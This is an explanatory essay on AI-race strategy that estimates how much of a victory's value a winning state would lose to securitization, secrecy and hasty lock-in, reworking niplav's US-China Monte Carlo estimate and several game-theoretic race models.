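# How much of the value of winning an AI race would be lost to securitization, secrecy and hasty lock-in

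## What is being estimated, and against which future

In an AI race, states or companies each try to build very capable AI before their rivals, expecting whoever gets there first to gain an advantage the others cannot easily take away. Most people who use the phrase mean a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work.

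A state or company could win an AI race, keep its AI under control, and still end up with a worse future than it could have had by going slowly. The quantity to estimate is how much worse, as a share of what the winner expected victory to be worth. Most warnings about such a race concern failures instead, in which the other side wins, the competition turns into a war, or the AI slips out of human control.

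### The race and the prize

People can move fast without being in a race. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gives the example of an event where people play chess all day but all the prizes are for checkers. Such an event is not a chess tournament. Likewise, many people may be building AI quickly although speed is not the best choice even for someone selfish.

Whether the United States and China are truly in a race is disputed. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches competent humans at most cognitive tasks. In November 2026 President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation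 of AI’* (2026). By contrast, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they think China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative of a race takes hold.

The prize is a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in AI large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two demanding conditions for superintelligence to provide such an advantage militarily. AI capability must leap ahead so fast that other states cannot keep pace with their own projects, and the AI must be able to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a rival that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not dominated. Mateusz, writing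 at the research group Convergence Analysis, doubts that the United States could meet these conditions any time soon, and notes that it failed to get its way in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents.

The value of winning also depends on what the winner does next. The essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges advocates of racing with a scenario in which the United States wins by a year, and China then declares an emergency and starts catching up. The United States could spend that year sabotaging Chinese data centres, license its AI to China, or just enjoy the economic growth. Anyone who puts a value on "winning" has assumed, knowingly or not, one of these very different futures.

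### Why an aligned victory can fall short

Here, an AI is aligned when it pursues the goals its controllers intend, whether or not those goals are good. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that an aligned system powerful enough to dominate humanity will work toward bad outcomes if the people directing it are thoughtless or malicious, and that plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power. The essay *ai centralization and the one ring* suggests that ordinary decency might not survive such power, because people mostly behave well when many others have about as much power as they do and everyone depends on everyone else. A small group that no longer needs anyone else may lose the pressures that restrained its motives.

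Katzke and Futerman also observe that a system that could overpower foreign militaries would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks and balances could survive. It is therefore hard to expect the full value of winning while dismissing the danger of abuse. Someone who doubts that AI will confer a decisive advantage should expect less abuse, but also less value from winning.

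Rendall and colleagues report the hope that AI-driven growth will largely end scarcity as a source of conflict, and that AI could help governments monitor agreements and avoid miscalculation. If everyone becomes rich and well advised, even a clumsy regime might lose little of the value. How far this holds depends on whether the winner shares the gains and listens to the advice, and alignment doesn't guarantee either.

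### The formula

Expected value is the average of the values of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The scale for these values has two fixed points. The *reference future*, against which losses are measured, has a value of 1. Unless stated otherwise, it is a future in which an international project builds aligned AI under no time pressure. The outcome in which AI escapes human control or pursues the wrong goals has a value of 0. The probability of that outcome is the *misalignment loss*, written *p*.

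With probability 1 − *p* the winner's AI is aligned. The value of the future that follows, as a fraction of the reference future, is the *outcome quality*, *q*. Adding the two branches gives *p* × 0 + (1 − *p*) × *q*, or simply

**value of winning = (1 − *p*) × *q***

In an invented case with *p* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.7, the value of winning is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the reference future. Misalignment accounts for 0.20 of the missing 0.44. The other 0.24 comes from the aligned branch, which has probability 0.8 and in which 0.3 of the value is lost. That 0.3 is the *institutional loss*, *d* = 1 − *q*, the share of value lost even though alignment succeeded.

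Since *q* is an average, two people can agree that it is 0.7 and still worry about different things. One may expect a mildly disappointing world, while the other sees a three-in-four chance of a future worth 0.9 and a one-in-four chance of a lasting dictatorship worth 0.1. The value of *q* can also fall below 0 or above 1, because a sufficiently cruel regime would be worse than no future at all, and a lucky winner might do better than the international project.

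The formula covers only what happens once a state has won the race. Katzke and Futerman describe three things that could keep a racing state from benefiting: war with a rival, loss of control over the AI, and concentration of power at home. Loss of control corresponds to *p*, and concentration of power is a large part of *d*. The formula omits the risk of war before victory and the chance of losing the race, so anyone deciding whether to race would need to add both.

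The closest published calculation to this one is in *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from the research group Forethought. The paper approximates the expected value of the future as Surviving times Flourishing. Surviving is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, so it covers engineered pandemics as well as AI. Flourishing is the expected value of the future given survival. The paper also notes that, on many moral views, a world run by misaligned AI would not be worth exactly zero. If that world were worth 0.1 in the invented case, the misaligned branch would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, raising the total from 0.56 to 0.58. The correction is small here, but it grows with *p*.

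### How much of the loss racing causes

*d* includes more than the loss caused by racing. Some of the shortfall would exist even without a race, because the winner is a single state or company with its own interests and bad habits, rather than an international project.

The *race-caused loss* is the part of the institutional loss that would not have occurred had the same actor built the AI without racing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state wins a race and reaches a future worth 0.70. Had it built the same AI without racing, with time for public debate and second thoughts, it would have reached 0.75. The institutional loss is 0.30 and the race-caused loss is 0.05, so a critic who blamed racing for the whole 0.30 would overstate its damage by a factor of six. For a different actor, the race could cause most of the loss. If a state would have reached 0.95 without racing but reaches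 0.70 by racing, the race causes 0.25 of the 0.30 loss.

The institutional loss measures the gain from switching to the international project, and the race-caused loss measures what the same actor would gain by slowing down. Neither is enough to decide whether a country should drop out of a race, because a rival might then win, and the rival's *q* could be even lower. Racing can also raise *p* by leaving less time for safety work, but that effect should be counted under misalignment.

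### Which future counts as 1

The unhurried international project is a convenient benchmark, and at least one published simulation of a race between the United States and China also uses it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines such a project as one that several governments sponsor and meaningfully oversee, and tentatively favours it over the feasible alternatives. Its own draft gives the United States 52 percent of the votes and limits founding membership to nine countries, a selection it acknowledges is unjust to most of the world's population. It lists more bureaucracy and harder information security as drawbacks compared with a purely American government project, and concentration of power as a drawback compared with regulated private firms. The draft also assumes that the project has competitors, whereas the reference future idealises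 this imperfect arrangement by removing the time pressure.

One alternative is the best feasible future, which Forethought places at the 99.99th centile of a person's beliefs about how good the future could be, so the person sees only a one in ten thousand chance of anything better. Nearly every outcome looks poor by that standard, and Forethought's illustrative figure for Flourishing is just 10 percent. Another alternative is the status quo, a world that carries on without superintelligence. The choice of alternative can change the answer completely, as the invented example below shows. A victory won by racing is worth 280 units in every row.

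| Reference future | Its value in units | *q* of the raced victory | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Unhurried international project | 400 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Status quo | 140 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Depending on what it is compared with, the same victory in an AI race loses most of the attainable value, loses under a third of it, or doubles what people have now. A strategist might prefer to count only improvements on the status quo, in which case the victory brings 140 units out of a possible 260, a loss of 46 percent. All of these figures are correct, but a percentage means very little unless the reference future is stated.

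### Whose value counts

Winners, their citizens and everyone else can value the same future differently. A ruling group that secures power permanently might put its own *q* above 1, while its citizens put theirs at 0.6 and people abroad at 0.4. Katzke and Futerman take the standpoint of states that put their own survival and security first. Forethought considers how much intelligent life from Earth changes the value of the universe. Mateusz distinguishes relative from absolute gains, since a country may come out of an arms race more powerful than its rival but worse off than if neither had raced. Unless a narrower group is named, *q* here covers everyone, with no extra weight for the winner.

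The estimate also depends on the time horizon. Twenty years of censorship under an emergency government is a heavy loss to the people who live through it, but close to nothing on a scale of a billion years, provided it ends. If it doesn't, the result is *lock-in*, where values, rulers or institutions become very hard to change for a very long time. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future will therefore attribute most of *d* to the chance of lock-in, while someone who counts only people alive today will attribute much more of it to the emergency itself.

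### Where the loss comes from

Four mechanisms could pull *q* below 1 after a race:

- *Securitization* means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics, and a government that treats AI this way may set aside the courts, legislatures and public arguments that would have caught its mistakes.
- Secrecy keeps the project from outsiders who could criticise it, and leaves what *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* describes as a tiny group of people with unprecedented power, even if their AI turns out to be aligned.
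- Military or executive control puts an obedient and enormously capable system under a single chain of command.
- Lasting institutional choices made too early can fix the distribution of power, or the values the AI serves, before anyone has had time to think them through.

These overlap, so adding four separate estimates would count some of the damage twice. Secrecy makes executive control easier to establish, and an emergency provides an excuse for both.

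### What the numbers can rest on

Nobody can measure *q* directly. The futures in question have not happened, nobody can run the race twice to compare a hurried world with an unhurried one, and people would disagree about the value of the results even if somebody could. Estimates have to come from judgement, models and history instead. In a judgement, a named person states a number and perhaps some reasons. A formal model of a race usually takes the value of victory as an assumption, so finding that value again in the results is no evidence for it.

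Historical analogies draw on real events, but they are loose. The favourite is the Manhattan Project, which Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* counts among the few races with real consequences, because a brief lead was enough to win the Second World War even though America's enemies soon had the bomb too. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* treats the same project as a warning. It continued after it was obvious that Germany and Japan had no serious rival programme, and the bomb then gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to build its own. On that account, the United States ended the war in a good position but could have ended it in a better one. This corresponds to a *q* below 1, though the history of the bomb does not show how far below.

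## A worked estimate for a race between the United States and China

At least one person, the pseudonymous blogger niplav (2024), has put numbers on every term in the formula. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing* compares the United States racing China to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) with letting China build it alone. Niplav expected racing to come out worse, but it came out slightly better.

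All the inputs are one person's judgements from July 2024. The calculation is still useful because it separates the quality of an aligned future (*q*) from the risk of catastrophe (*p*), so a reader can change either one and see how the result changes.

### The inputs

In a Monte Carlo analysis, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and calculates the result. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the average result is the estimate. niplav used 100,000 draws. The reference future is again the unhurried international project, here a multinational consortium. niplav claims only that this future would be better than extinction, which counts as 0, not that it would be good or even acceptable.

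| Outcome | Mean *q* (standard deviation) | Mean *p* | (1 − *p*) × *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| International consortium | 1.00 (0.10) | 2% | 0.98 |
| United States wins a race | 0.95 (0.25) | 10% | 0.855 |
| China wins a race | 0.80 (0.50) | 20% | 0.64 |
| China builds it unopposed | 0.85 (0.45) | 15% | 0.72 |

About two-thirds of the draws fall within one standard deviation of the mean, which is between 0.70 and 1.20 for American victories and between 0.30 and 1.30 for Chinese victories in a race.

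In niplav's estimate, the risk of catastrophe is higher for China because worries about alignment had gained less support there. The gap is only ten percentage points because niplav thinks success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, and much less on effort. Niplav also thinks that a worried Chinese leadership could impose its view on the whole country, whereas in the United States the issue would immediately become partisan.

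niplav gives several reasons for assigning a fairly high value to a Chinese victory. Nearly all governments are expected to do badly at what matters most, settling the universe after a long period of moral reflection. Which country holds power at a turning point may also matter little in the long run. Daily life in China seems tolerable for most people, and niplav would not give up a tenth of a lifespan to avoid living there. The persecution of the Uyghurs is a glaring exception, which the post does not try to quantify. niplav adds 0.05 if there is no race, because China would then have more time to reflect, consult its population and reverse attempts to seize power.

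### Racing against ceding

Racing came out at 0.754 and ceding at 0.722. One printout in the post mislabels 0.754 as the result for not racing, but a later printout labels it correctly, and multiplying the means by hand confirms the later label.

niplav published only totals like these. The breakdowns and thresholds that follow are new arithmetic on the same means.

In this model, racing and ceding carry almost the same risk of catastrophe, at 14.7 percent for racing (averaged over American and Chinese wins) and 15 percent for ceding. Racing comes out ahead almost entirely because the aligned futures it leads to have a higher average value, *q*, of 0.88 against 0.85 for ceding.

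The claim is also fragile. If an unopposed China faced a risk of 11 percent instead of 15, ceding would be worth as much as racing. One reader of the post thought that even an unopposed China would be safer than a racing America, which would put China's risk below 10 percent and reverse the result. The post's risk figures are meant to suit a typical reader, but in the discussion afterwards the author gave personal estimates of roughly 60 percent, mostly from race scenarios, and 45 percent without a race. Those numbers also reverse the result, making racing worth about 0.35 and ceding about 0.47.

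### The implied institutional loss

An American victory in a race falls 0.145 short of the reference future. Misalignment accounts for 0.10 of this shortfall. The institutional loss accounts for the other 0.045, which is 5 percent of the remaining 0.90, because *q* is 0.95. For a Chinese victory in a race, the two losses are much closer, at 0.20 for misalignment and 0.16 for the institutional loss.

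The loss caused by racing can be calculated only for China, whose *q* falls from 0.85 to 0.80 when it has to race. That drop is a quarter of China's institutional loss of 0.20. niplav gives no number for an unhurried American victory, but ranks it above a raced one, at 0.95, and below the consortium, at 1. The American loss from racing must therefore be smaller than 0.05.

These losses are small given that niplav also sees a 35 percent chance that American decision-makers would stop listening to the public and take all power for themselves. Suppose that American victories without a power grab are worth 1 on average, and that power grabs cause the entire shortfall of 0.05. A power grab would then reduce the value by 0.05 ÷ 0.35, or about 14 percent. A permanent American oligarchy would be worth about 0.86, more than the 0.80 niplav assigns to a Chinese victory in the same race.

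The cap of 14 percent can rise only if the other American victories are better than the reference future. If power grabs make up the worst 35 percent of the draws, they average 0.69, and the remaining victories average 1.09. An ordinary American win would then be worth 9 percent more than a win by the patient international consortium, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that either the 0.95 or the 35 percent is too high.

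A small correction would change the advice. With all the other inputs fixed, racing is no longer better than ceding once *q* for the United States drops below about 0.88. If the other American victories are worth 1, a power grab that destroyed a third of the value would be enough to push *q* below that threshold.

### How often the United States wins

niplav put China about one year behind, yet in the simulation the United States wins only about 53 percent of races. The post does not print this rate, but it follows from the published total, because no other mix of 0.855 and 0.64 gives 0.754.

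The low rate is an artefact of the method. For each country, the program draws a date for transformative AI, with 70 percent of the weight on dates around 2035 and 30 percent on dates around 2060, and China's dates set one year later. The range is wide because it is unclear how hard the technology is to build. The difficulty should be the same for both countries, but the program draws the two dates independently, so in one draw the United States may get there in 2060 and China in 2034. A one-year lead makes little difference when the gaps are that large. The author partly admits the problem, noting that the gaps are larger than any real lead would be.

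A reader suggested fixing this by giving both countries the same date, then delaying China's by one year, give or take a year. The United States would then win about 84 percent of the time, and racing would be worth 0.82. The author later tied China's date to the American one and reported no perceptible change, which is hard to reconcile with this arithmetic unless the new version still contained a lot of noise.

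The forecast dates now look late. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly and that many people expect it within a decade. But moving both countries' dates earlier by the same amount would not change the result, because only the gap between the dates and the noise around that gap affect who wins.

Evidence on computing power points to a win rate well above 53 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put American computing power at ten times China's in late 2025, and growing. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the United States keeps its lead even if China quickly pools nearly all its chips in one project while the United States barely pools any. The models themselves are closer in performance. According to Futurism, Stanford's 2026 report on AI found that American and Chinese models had traded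 places at the top of performance rankings several times since early 2025. Computing power is probably the better guide to who will win, but neither kind of evidence gives a probability.

With an illustrative figure of 80 percent, racing is worth 0.81. Ceding becomes equally valuable if *q* for the United States falls to about 0.83, which is still an institutional loss of only 17 percent.

A strong American lead also makes racing less necessary. In the model, the United States has no chance of finishing first if it doesn't race. With *p* and *q* unchanged, not racing would match the published value of racing if the United States still won about a quarter of the time. If racing gave it an 80 percent chance of winning, it would have to win about two-thirds of the time without racing to do as well. A slower project should also have a lower *p*, which would reduce both thresholds. China might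 slow down too, since Rendall and colleagues see little sign that it is set on racing yet.

### The chance an international project needs

niplav also considered a third choice, in which the United States tries to persuade China to join the consortium and cedes the race if it fails. The author tested two chances of success. At 10 percent the attempt was worth 0.748, slightly less than racing, and at 20 percent it was worth 0.774. The post therefore gives 20 percent as the chance at which advocacy becomes worthwhile. The actual crossing point is about 12 percent, which matters because one of the characters in the post finds 10 percent believable and 20 percent too high. If the United States would win 80 percent of races, the crossing point rises to about 35 percent.

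Both thresholds depend on the assumption that a failed negotiation leaves the United States out of the race. An advocate of an international project objected that supporters of a treaty need not stop work while the other side continues. If the United States would resume racing after talks failed, negotiating is worthwhile even with a small chance of success, provided the talks don't reduce its lead too much.

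The calculation also leaves out the effect of delay. niplav expects the consortium to take about 20 years longer than a racing United States to develop transformative AI, but does not decide whether the delay would be bad. That depends on whether life is better after transformative AI than before it, which niplav thinks is likely but far from certain.

### Is an American victory worth more than a Chinese one?

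*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the 0.80. It considers a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) from a broadly utilitarian standpoint. OscarD thinks the average person in it might live fairly well, because an unassailable government would have less reason to fear dissent and superintelligence could save a planned economy from disasters like the Great Leap Forward. OscarD also concedes that entrenched authoritarian regimes have rarely loosened their control.

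The larger loss, in this view, is missed moral progress. Over recent centuries people have widened their concern to include peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and OscarD believes that most of these changes began in the West. The best futures probably depend on further changes that would look strange today, and a society that tolerates disagreement is more likely to find them. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage but is far more pluralistic, so OscarD blames China's system of government rather than its culture.

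If this is right, a Chinese victory could be worth far less than 0.80. OscarD is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better but quite uncertain by how much, and gives no figure. The 0.30 in the table below is an invented value, and any value not listed in a row is the same as niplav's.

| Case | Racing | Ceding | Success chance an international project needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published means | 0.754 | 0.722 | 12% |
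| United States wins 80% of races | 0.81 | 0.72 | 35% |
| Chinese victory worth 0.30, raced or not | 0.57 | 0.26 | 43% |
| American victory worth 0.80, like a raced Chinese one | 0.68 | 0.72 | None, as ceding already beats racing |

Assigning a low value to a Chinese victory makes racing look much better, but the argument for doing so also undermines the 0.95 assigned to an American one. If most of the value lies in centuries of open moral inquiry, a hurried American project with a 35 percent chance of ending in a power grab is unlikely to preserve nearly all of it. Suppose an American victory were worth 0.50 and a Chinese one 0.30. Racing would still come out ahead, 0.35 to 0.26, even though the American institutional loss would be 50 percent instead of 5. A country can therefore have good reason to race even if its victory would lose half the value of the future, as long as its rival's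 victory would lose more.

niplav and OscarD disagree partly because they compare outcomes with different futures. niplav's table gives a consortium of governments a value of 1. niplav expects almost every government to miss most of what is possible, and a consortium might well miss it too, so the other outcomes score closer to 1 than they would against a better future. OscarD compares outcomes with an excellent future, and by that standard all four outcomes in niplav's table might score poorly.

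Replying to OscarD, Wei Dai, a cryptographer and long-time writer on AI risk, was torn but leaned slightly towards the Chinese-led future, despite his family's history with the CCP. He pointed out that, along with good moral ideas, the West has harmful ones, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. He also doubted that Western government would survive the arrival of AGI. He thought Western subcultures might break away into self-sufficient colonies with vast computing power and their own rules, and outsiders could not stop what happened inside them. He considered both futures extremely risky if the transition to AGI comes soon.

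His position corresponds roughly to the last row of the table. Racing is the worse option in that row, and would be even if the United States had an 80 percent chance of winning.

Another commenter objected that the outlook of China's leaders has changed enormously several times in the past century, so it makes little sense to judge a distant future by the party as it is today. OscarD replied that a ruler with superintelligence could stop such changes, an answer that applies equally to an American ruler.

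Public opinion in other countries gives little support to the idea that an American victory would clearly be better for humanity. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026), a survey of three dozen countries, also found more confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump. These opinions are about present governments and could shift after the next election. Anthropic, an American AI developer with an interest in the outcome, argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the winner stays a democracy.

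### The survey on eternal punishment

Wei Dai's remark about punishment prompted David Althaus, who studies the risks of fanatical ideologies, to cite a survey he and colleagues had recently run in several countries. They asked, for example, whether respondents would create a system that made people who deserved it feel unbearable pain forever. To count as consistent supporters, respondents also had to choose "forever" from eleven possible durations and say that at least 1 percent of people deserved such pain. About 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents met this standard, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. Althaus concluded that this issue, if anything, counts against a Chinese-led future.

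Wei Dai suspected bad data because a table in the survey's supplementary material seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents condemned at least 58 percent of humanity. Althaus explained that the table included people who had failed attention checks or contradicted themselves. About 1,084 of the roughly 3,000 respondents passed, and a quarter of the Chinese respondents in that group condemned at least 10 percent. Wei Dai replied that if so many Chinese respondents had been careless, the ones who passed might still be less reliable than the Americans.

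Althaus's co-author Clare Harris answered that the share of consistent supporters barely changed when the team included the respondents it had excluded. A rough calculation supports her. Someone clicking at random has a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a question on a seven-point scale and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever", so they would pass both tests only about 4 percent of the time. Random answers would therefore lower the Chinese figure. However, people who always chose the highest option would raise it, and online surveys on such abstract questions are unreliable in any case.

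Even if the gap is real, it is weak evidence about whether 0.95 and 0.80 are right. The gap between the two populations is a few percentage points, and a large majority in both countries fell outside the group. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested in the same discussion that if power is concentrated, the leaders' values are what count, and the survey did not measure those.

### Normal distributions and rare disasters

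niplav modelled the value of each future with a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve, but admitted not knowing whether the true distribution leans towards very good or very bad outcomes. Oddly, under this model about 42 percent of raced American victories turn out better than the average consortium future, but fewer than 4 percent are worth less than half of the reference future. If 35 percent of these victories involve a power grab, nearly all of those grabs must be fairly mild. A curve with two peaks, one for ordinary victories and one for power grabs, would fit niplav's stated beliefs better.

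The curve also makes an outcome worse than extinction very unlikely if the United States wins a race, at about 1 in 14,000, compared with about 1 in 18 if China wins one. One commenter on OscarD's essay expected the opposite, that American leadership would bring more variety and therefore a greater chance of the very worst outcomes.

A character in the post recommends lognormal distributions instead, which never go below zero and have a long tail of very good outcomes. With the same means and standard deviations, the median value of a Chinese victory in a race would fall from 0.80 to about 0.68, offset by a few very good outcomes. The averages for racing and ceding would stay the same, because they depend only on the means. A lognormal would also rule out futures worse than extinction, which were the subject of the survey.

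Rare disasters matter when they change the mean. Suppose, for illustration, that an American victory had a 1 percent chance of leading to a future worth −10, a world of deliberate mass torture. *q* for the United States would drop from 0.95 to 0.84, below the threshold of 0.88, and the institutional loss would more than triple. If a Chinese victory carried the same 1 percent chance, racing would still come out ahead, though both options would be worth less. The choice between racing and ceding therefore depends on how the two countries' worst cases differ, and the institutional loss depends on how bad those cases are, so using a bell curve centred on 0.95 means making assumptions about both.

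### Later estimates

No later published estimate seems to value all of these outcomes separately. One reader of the post had built a rough draft of a similar model in which racing came out worse, and had to contort the inputs to reverse that result. A model from RAND, a policy research organisation, compares the perceived benefits of moving first with perceived risks such as uncontrolled AI and war. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study how the United States and China respond to each other, which niplav regretted leaving out. Rendall and colleagues argue against racing without assigning values to the outcomes.

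Some readers thought the estimate was false precision, and that an author who picks so many numbers by feel might as well just rank the outcomes. niplav replied that a ranking isn't enough to decide whether to take a gamble, because that also requires probabilities and the size of the differences between outcomes. This is correct. In this estimate, lowering the value of an American victory from 0.95 to 0.87 leaves the ranking the same but changes the advice from racing to ceding.

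## What models of AI races assume a safe victory is worth

niplav had to put a value on an aligned American victory and chose 0.95. Researchers who model AI races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, need such a value too, and they usually choose 1. In their models, hurrying makes a disaster more likely, but a winner that escapes the disaster collects the full prize, exactly as if it had taken its time. The institutional loss is therefore zero by assumption.

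### Enmity between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later authors still draw on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

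A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Here *e* is the enmity between teams, *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the highest capability a team can have, so a large *μ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With two teams and *μ* = 1, full enmity (*e* = 1) gives a 50 percent chance of disaster, while an enmity of 0.5 gives no chance of disaster. With five teams and full enmity, the chance rises to 80 percent.

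Enmity lowers only the loser's payoff, so it doesn't measure how good the outcome is. niplav values a Chinese victory in a race at 0.80 and an American one at 0.95, which implies an *e* of about 0.16. The model has no term for the 0.05 by which the American victory falls short of 1.

If a team's own success is worth *q* instead of 1, and a rival's success is still worth 1 − *e*, the same derivation gives *s* = *μq* ÷ [*n*(*q* − 1 + *e*)]. At full enmity *q* cancels out, because everything the team cares about shrinks in proportion. With less enmity, a lower *q* makes teams more careful, because winning is then a smaller improvement on a rival's success. For two teams with *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 cuts the chance of disaster from 50 to 33 percent.

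Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability. This seems to favour keeping results secret, and the only drawback they note is that secrecy can hinder trust between teams. Their payoffs do not allow for the possibility that secrecy makes the winner's future worse.

Counting a lasting dictatorship as a disaster would let the model include the worst institutional failures, but it would misrepresent how to prevent them. In the model, only safety precautions make disasters less likely, and precautions that keep an AI under control do nothing to stop a president or a general from misusing it. The broader definition also couldn't represent a victory worth 0.7 or 0.9, because every outcome for the winner would still be either perfect or worthless.

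### Recent models with the same prize

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the last stage of a race, when each of two players must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other does. Waiting allows more safety research, which raises the probability *π* that the AGI is aligned. If it is aligned, the leader receives (1 − *S*)*V*, where *V* is the value of AGI and *S* is the share that goes to the follower. The model also subtracts a development cost, *I*, from the leader's payoff, but it subtracts nothing for deploying in a hurry.

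In Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to deploy first. Both players suffer it equally whoever deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. With *S* = 0, a player deploys when *V* exceeds *I* ÷ *π*.

If an institutional loss reduced only the leader's prize, it would not cancel in this way. The threshold would become *I* ÷ (*πq*), which is 25 percent higher at *q* = 0.8. Reducing the value of victory would therefore discourage deployment, which even the prospect of a huge catastrophe doesn't do, but the effect would be slight if building the AI costs little compared with the prize.

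Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of existential catastrophe but delays arrival. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In a summary by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Neither the abstract nor the summary describes any harm from haste except catastrophe, so this model appears to make the same assumption.

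Other models from 2026 make the same assumption. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm's profits depend on its own capability and its rival's until a disaster ends those profits, and the model has no term for how a firm gained its lead. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that develops AI unsafely may lose everything in a random draw, but otherwise it keeps its earnings and the whole prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the motives that make labs race, but again only a catastrophe can destroy the prize.

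This assumption is fairly reasonable for firms, because customers will probably pay as much for a rushed product as for one developed slowly, as long as it works. The assumption is much harder to accept when the winner is a state and the prize includes the kind of government its people will live under.

### The choice between racing and pausing

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when it would be in the interest of each of two rival states to stop developing superintelligence. Each state either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe (*s* = 1), or races with *s* = 0.85, so a racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 percent after looking at surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave disasters of this size at least a 10 percent chance.

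A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W*, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. At *C* = 1, it is as far below zero as a safe win is above it, and *C* can be larger than that. If *s*′ is the rival's level of safety, the expected payoff is

**P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]**

A racing state that avoids catastrophe receives the same 1 as a state that paused and won.

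In an illustrative case, two states are evenly matched, one pauses, and *W* = 1, so losing is worth nothing. Racing raises the other state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. This is close to a case plotted by Roussel and colleagues, whose formulas give a racing state a 0.82 chance of winning against a pausing rival.

Pausing is worth 0.5. Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), or 0.68 − 0.12*C*. The two are equal at *C* = 1.5, so pausing is better if the state regards a catastrophe as more than 1.5 times as bad as a safe win is good. The general formula in the paper's appendix gives the same answer.

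If a raced victory is worth *q* and a victory after pausing keeps its full value of 1, racing is worth 0.8 × (0.85*q* − 0.15*C*). The first column of thresholds in the table covers this case. The other two cover the cases where pausing doesn't protect the value of victory and where the rival is already racing.

| *q* of a raced victory | Threshold for *C* if the rival pauses | The same, if a paused victory is also worth *q* | Threshold for *C* if the rival races |
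|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 7.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 1.35 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 1.20 | 4.7 |

An institutional loss of 20 percent lowers the threshold by three-quarters. The threshold reaches zero when *q* is about 0.735, and pausing is then better even if a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race. Catastrophe also has a value of zero in the formula (1 − *p*) × *q*, so anyone who uses that scale should prefer pausing in this case once a victory won by racing loses more than about 27 percent of its value.

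### Why a small loss moves the threshold so far

Out of 100 races against a pausing rival, the racing state wins safely in 68, causes a catastrophe in 12 and loses the other 20. If *q*, the value of a safe victory, drops by 0.1, the state loses a total of 6.8 across the 68 safe victories. Each of the 12 catastrophes would have to be 0.57 worse to do the same damage, so the threshold falls by 0.57.

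Racing has only a small advantage over pausing, even when the state gives no weight to the harm a catastrophe would do (*C* = 0). It earns 68 over the 100 races, compared with 50 for pausing. A 10 percent institutional loss takes 6.8 from racing's total, which cuts its advantage from 18 to 11.2.

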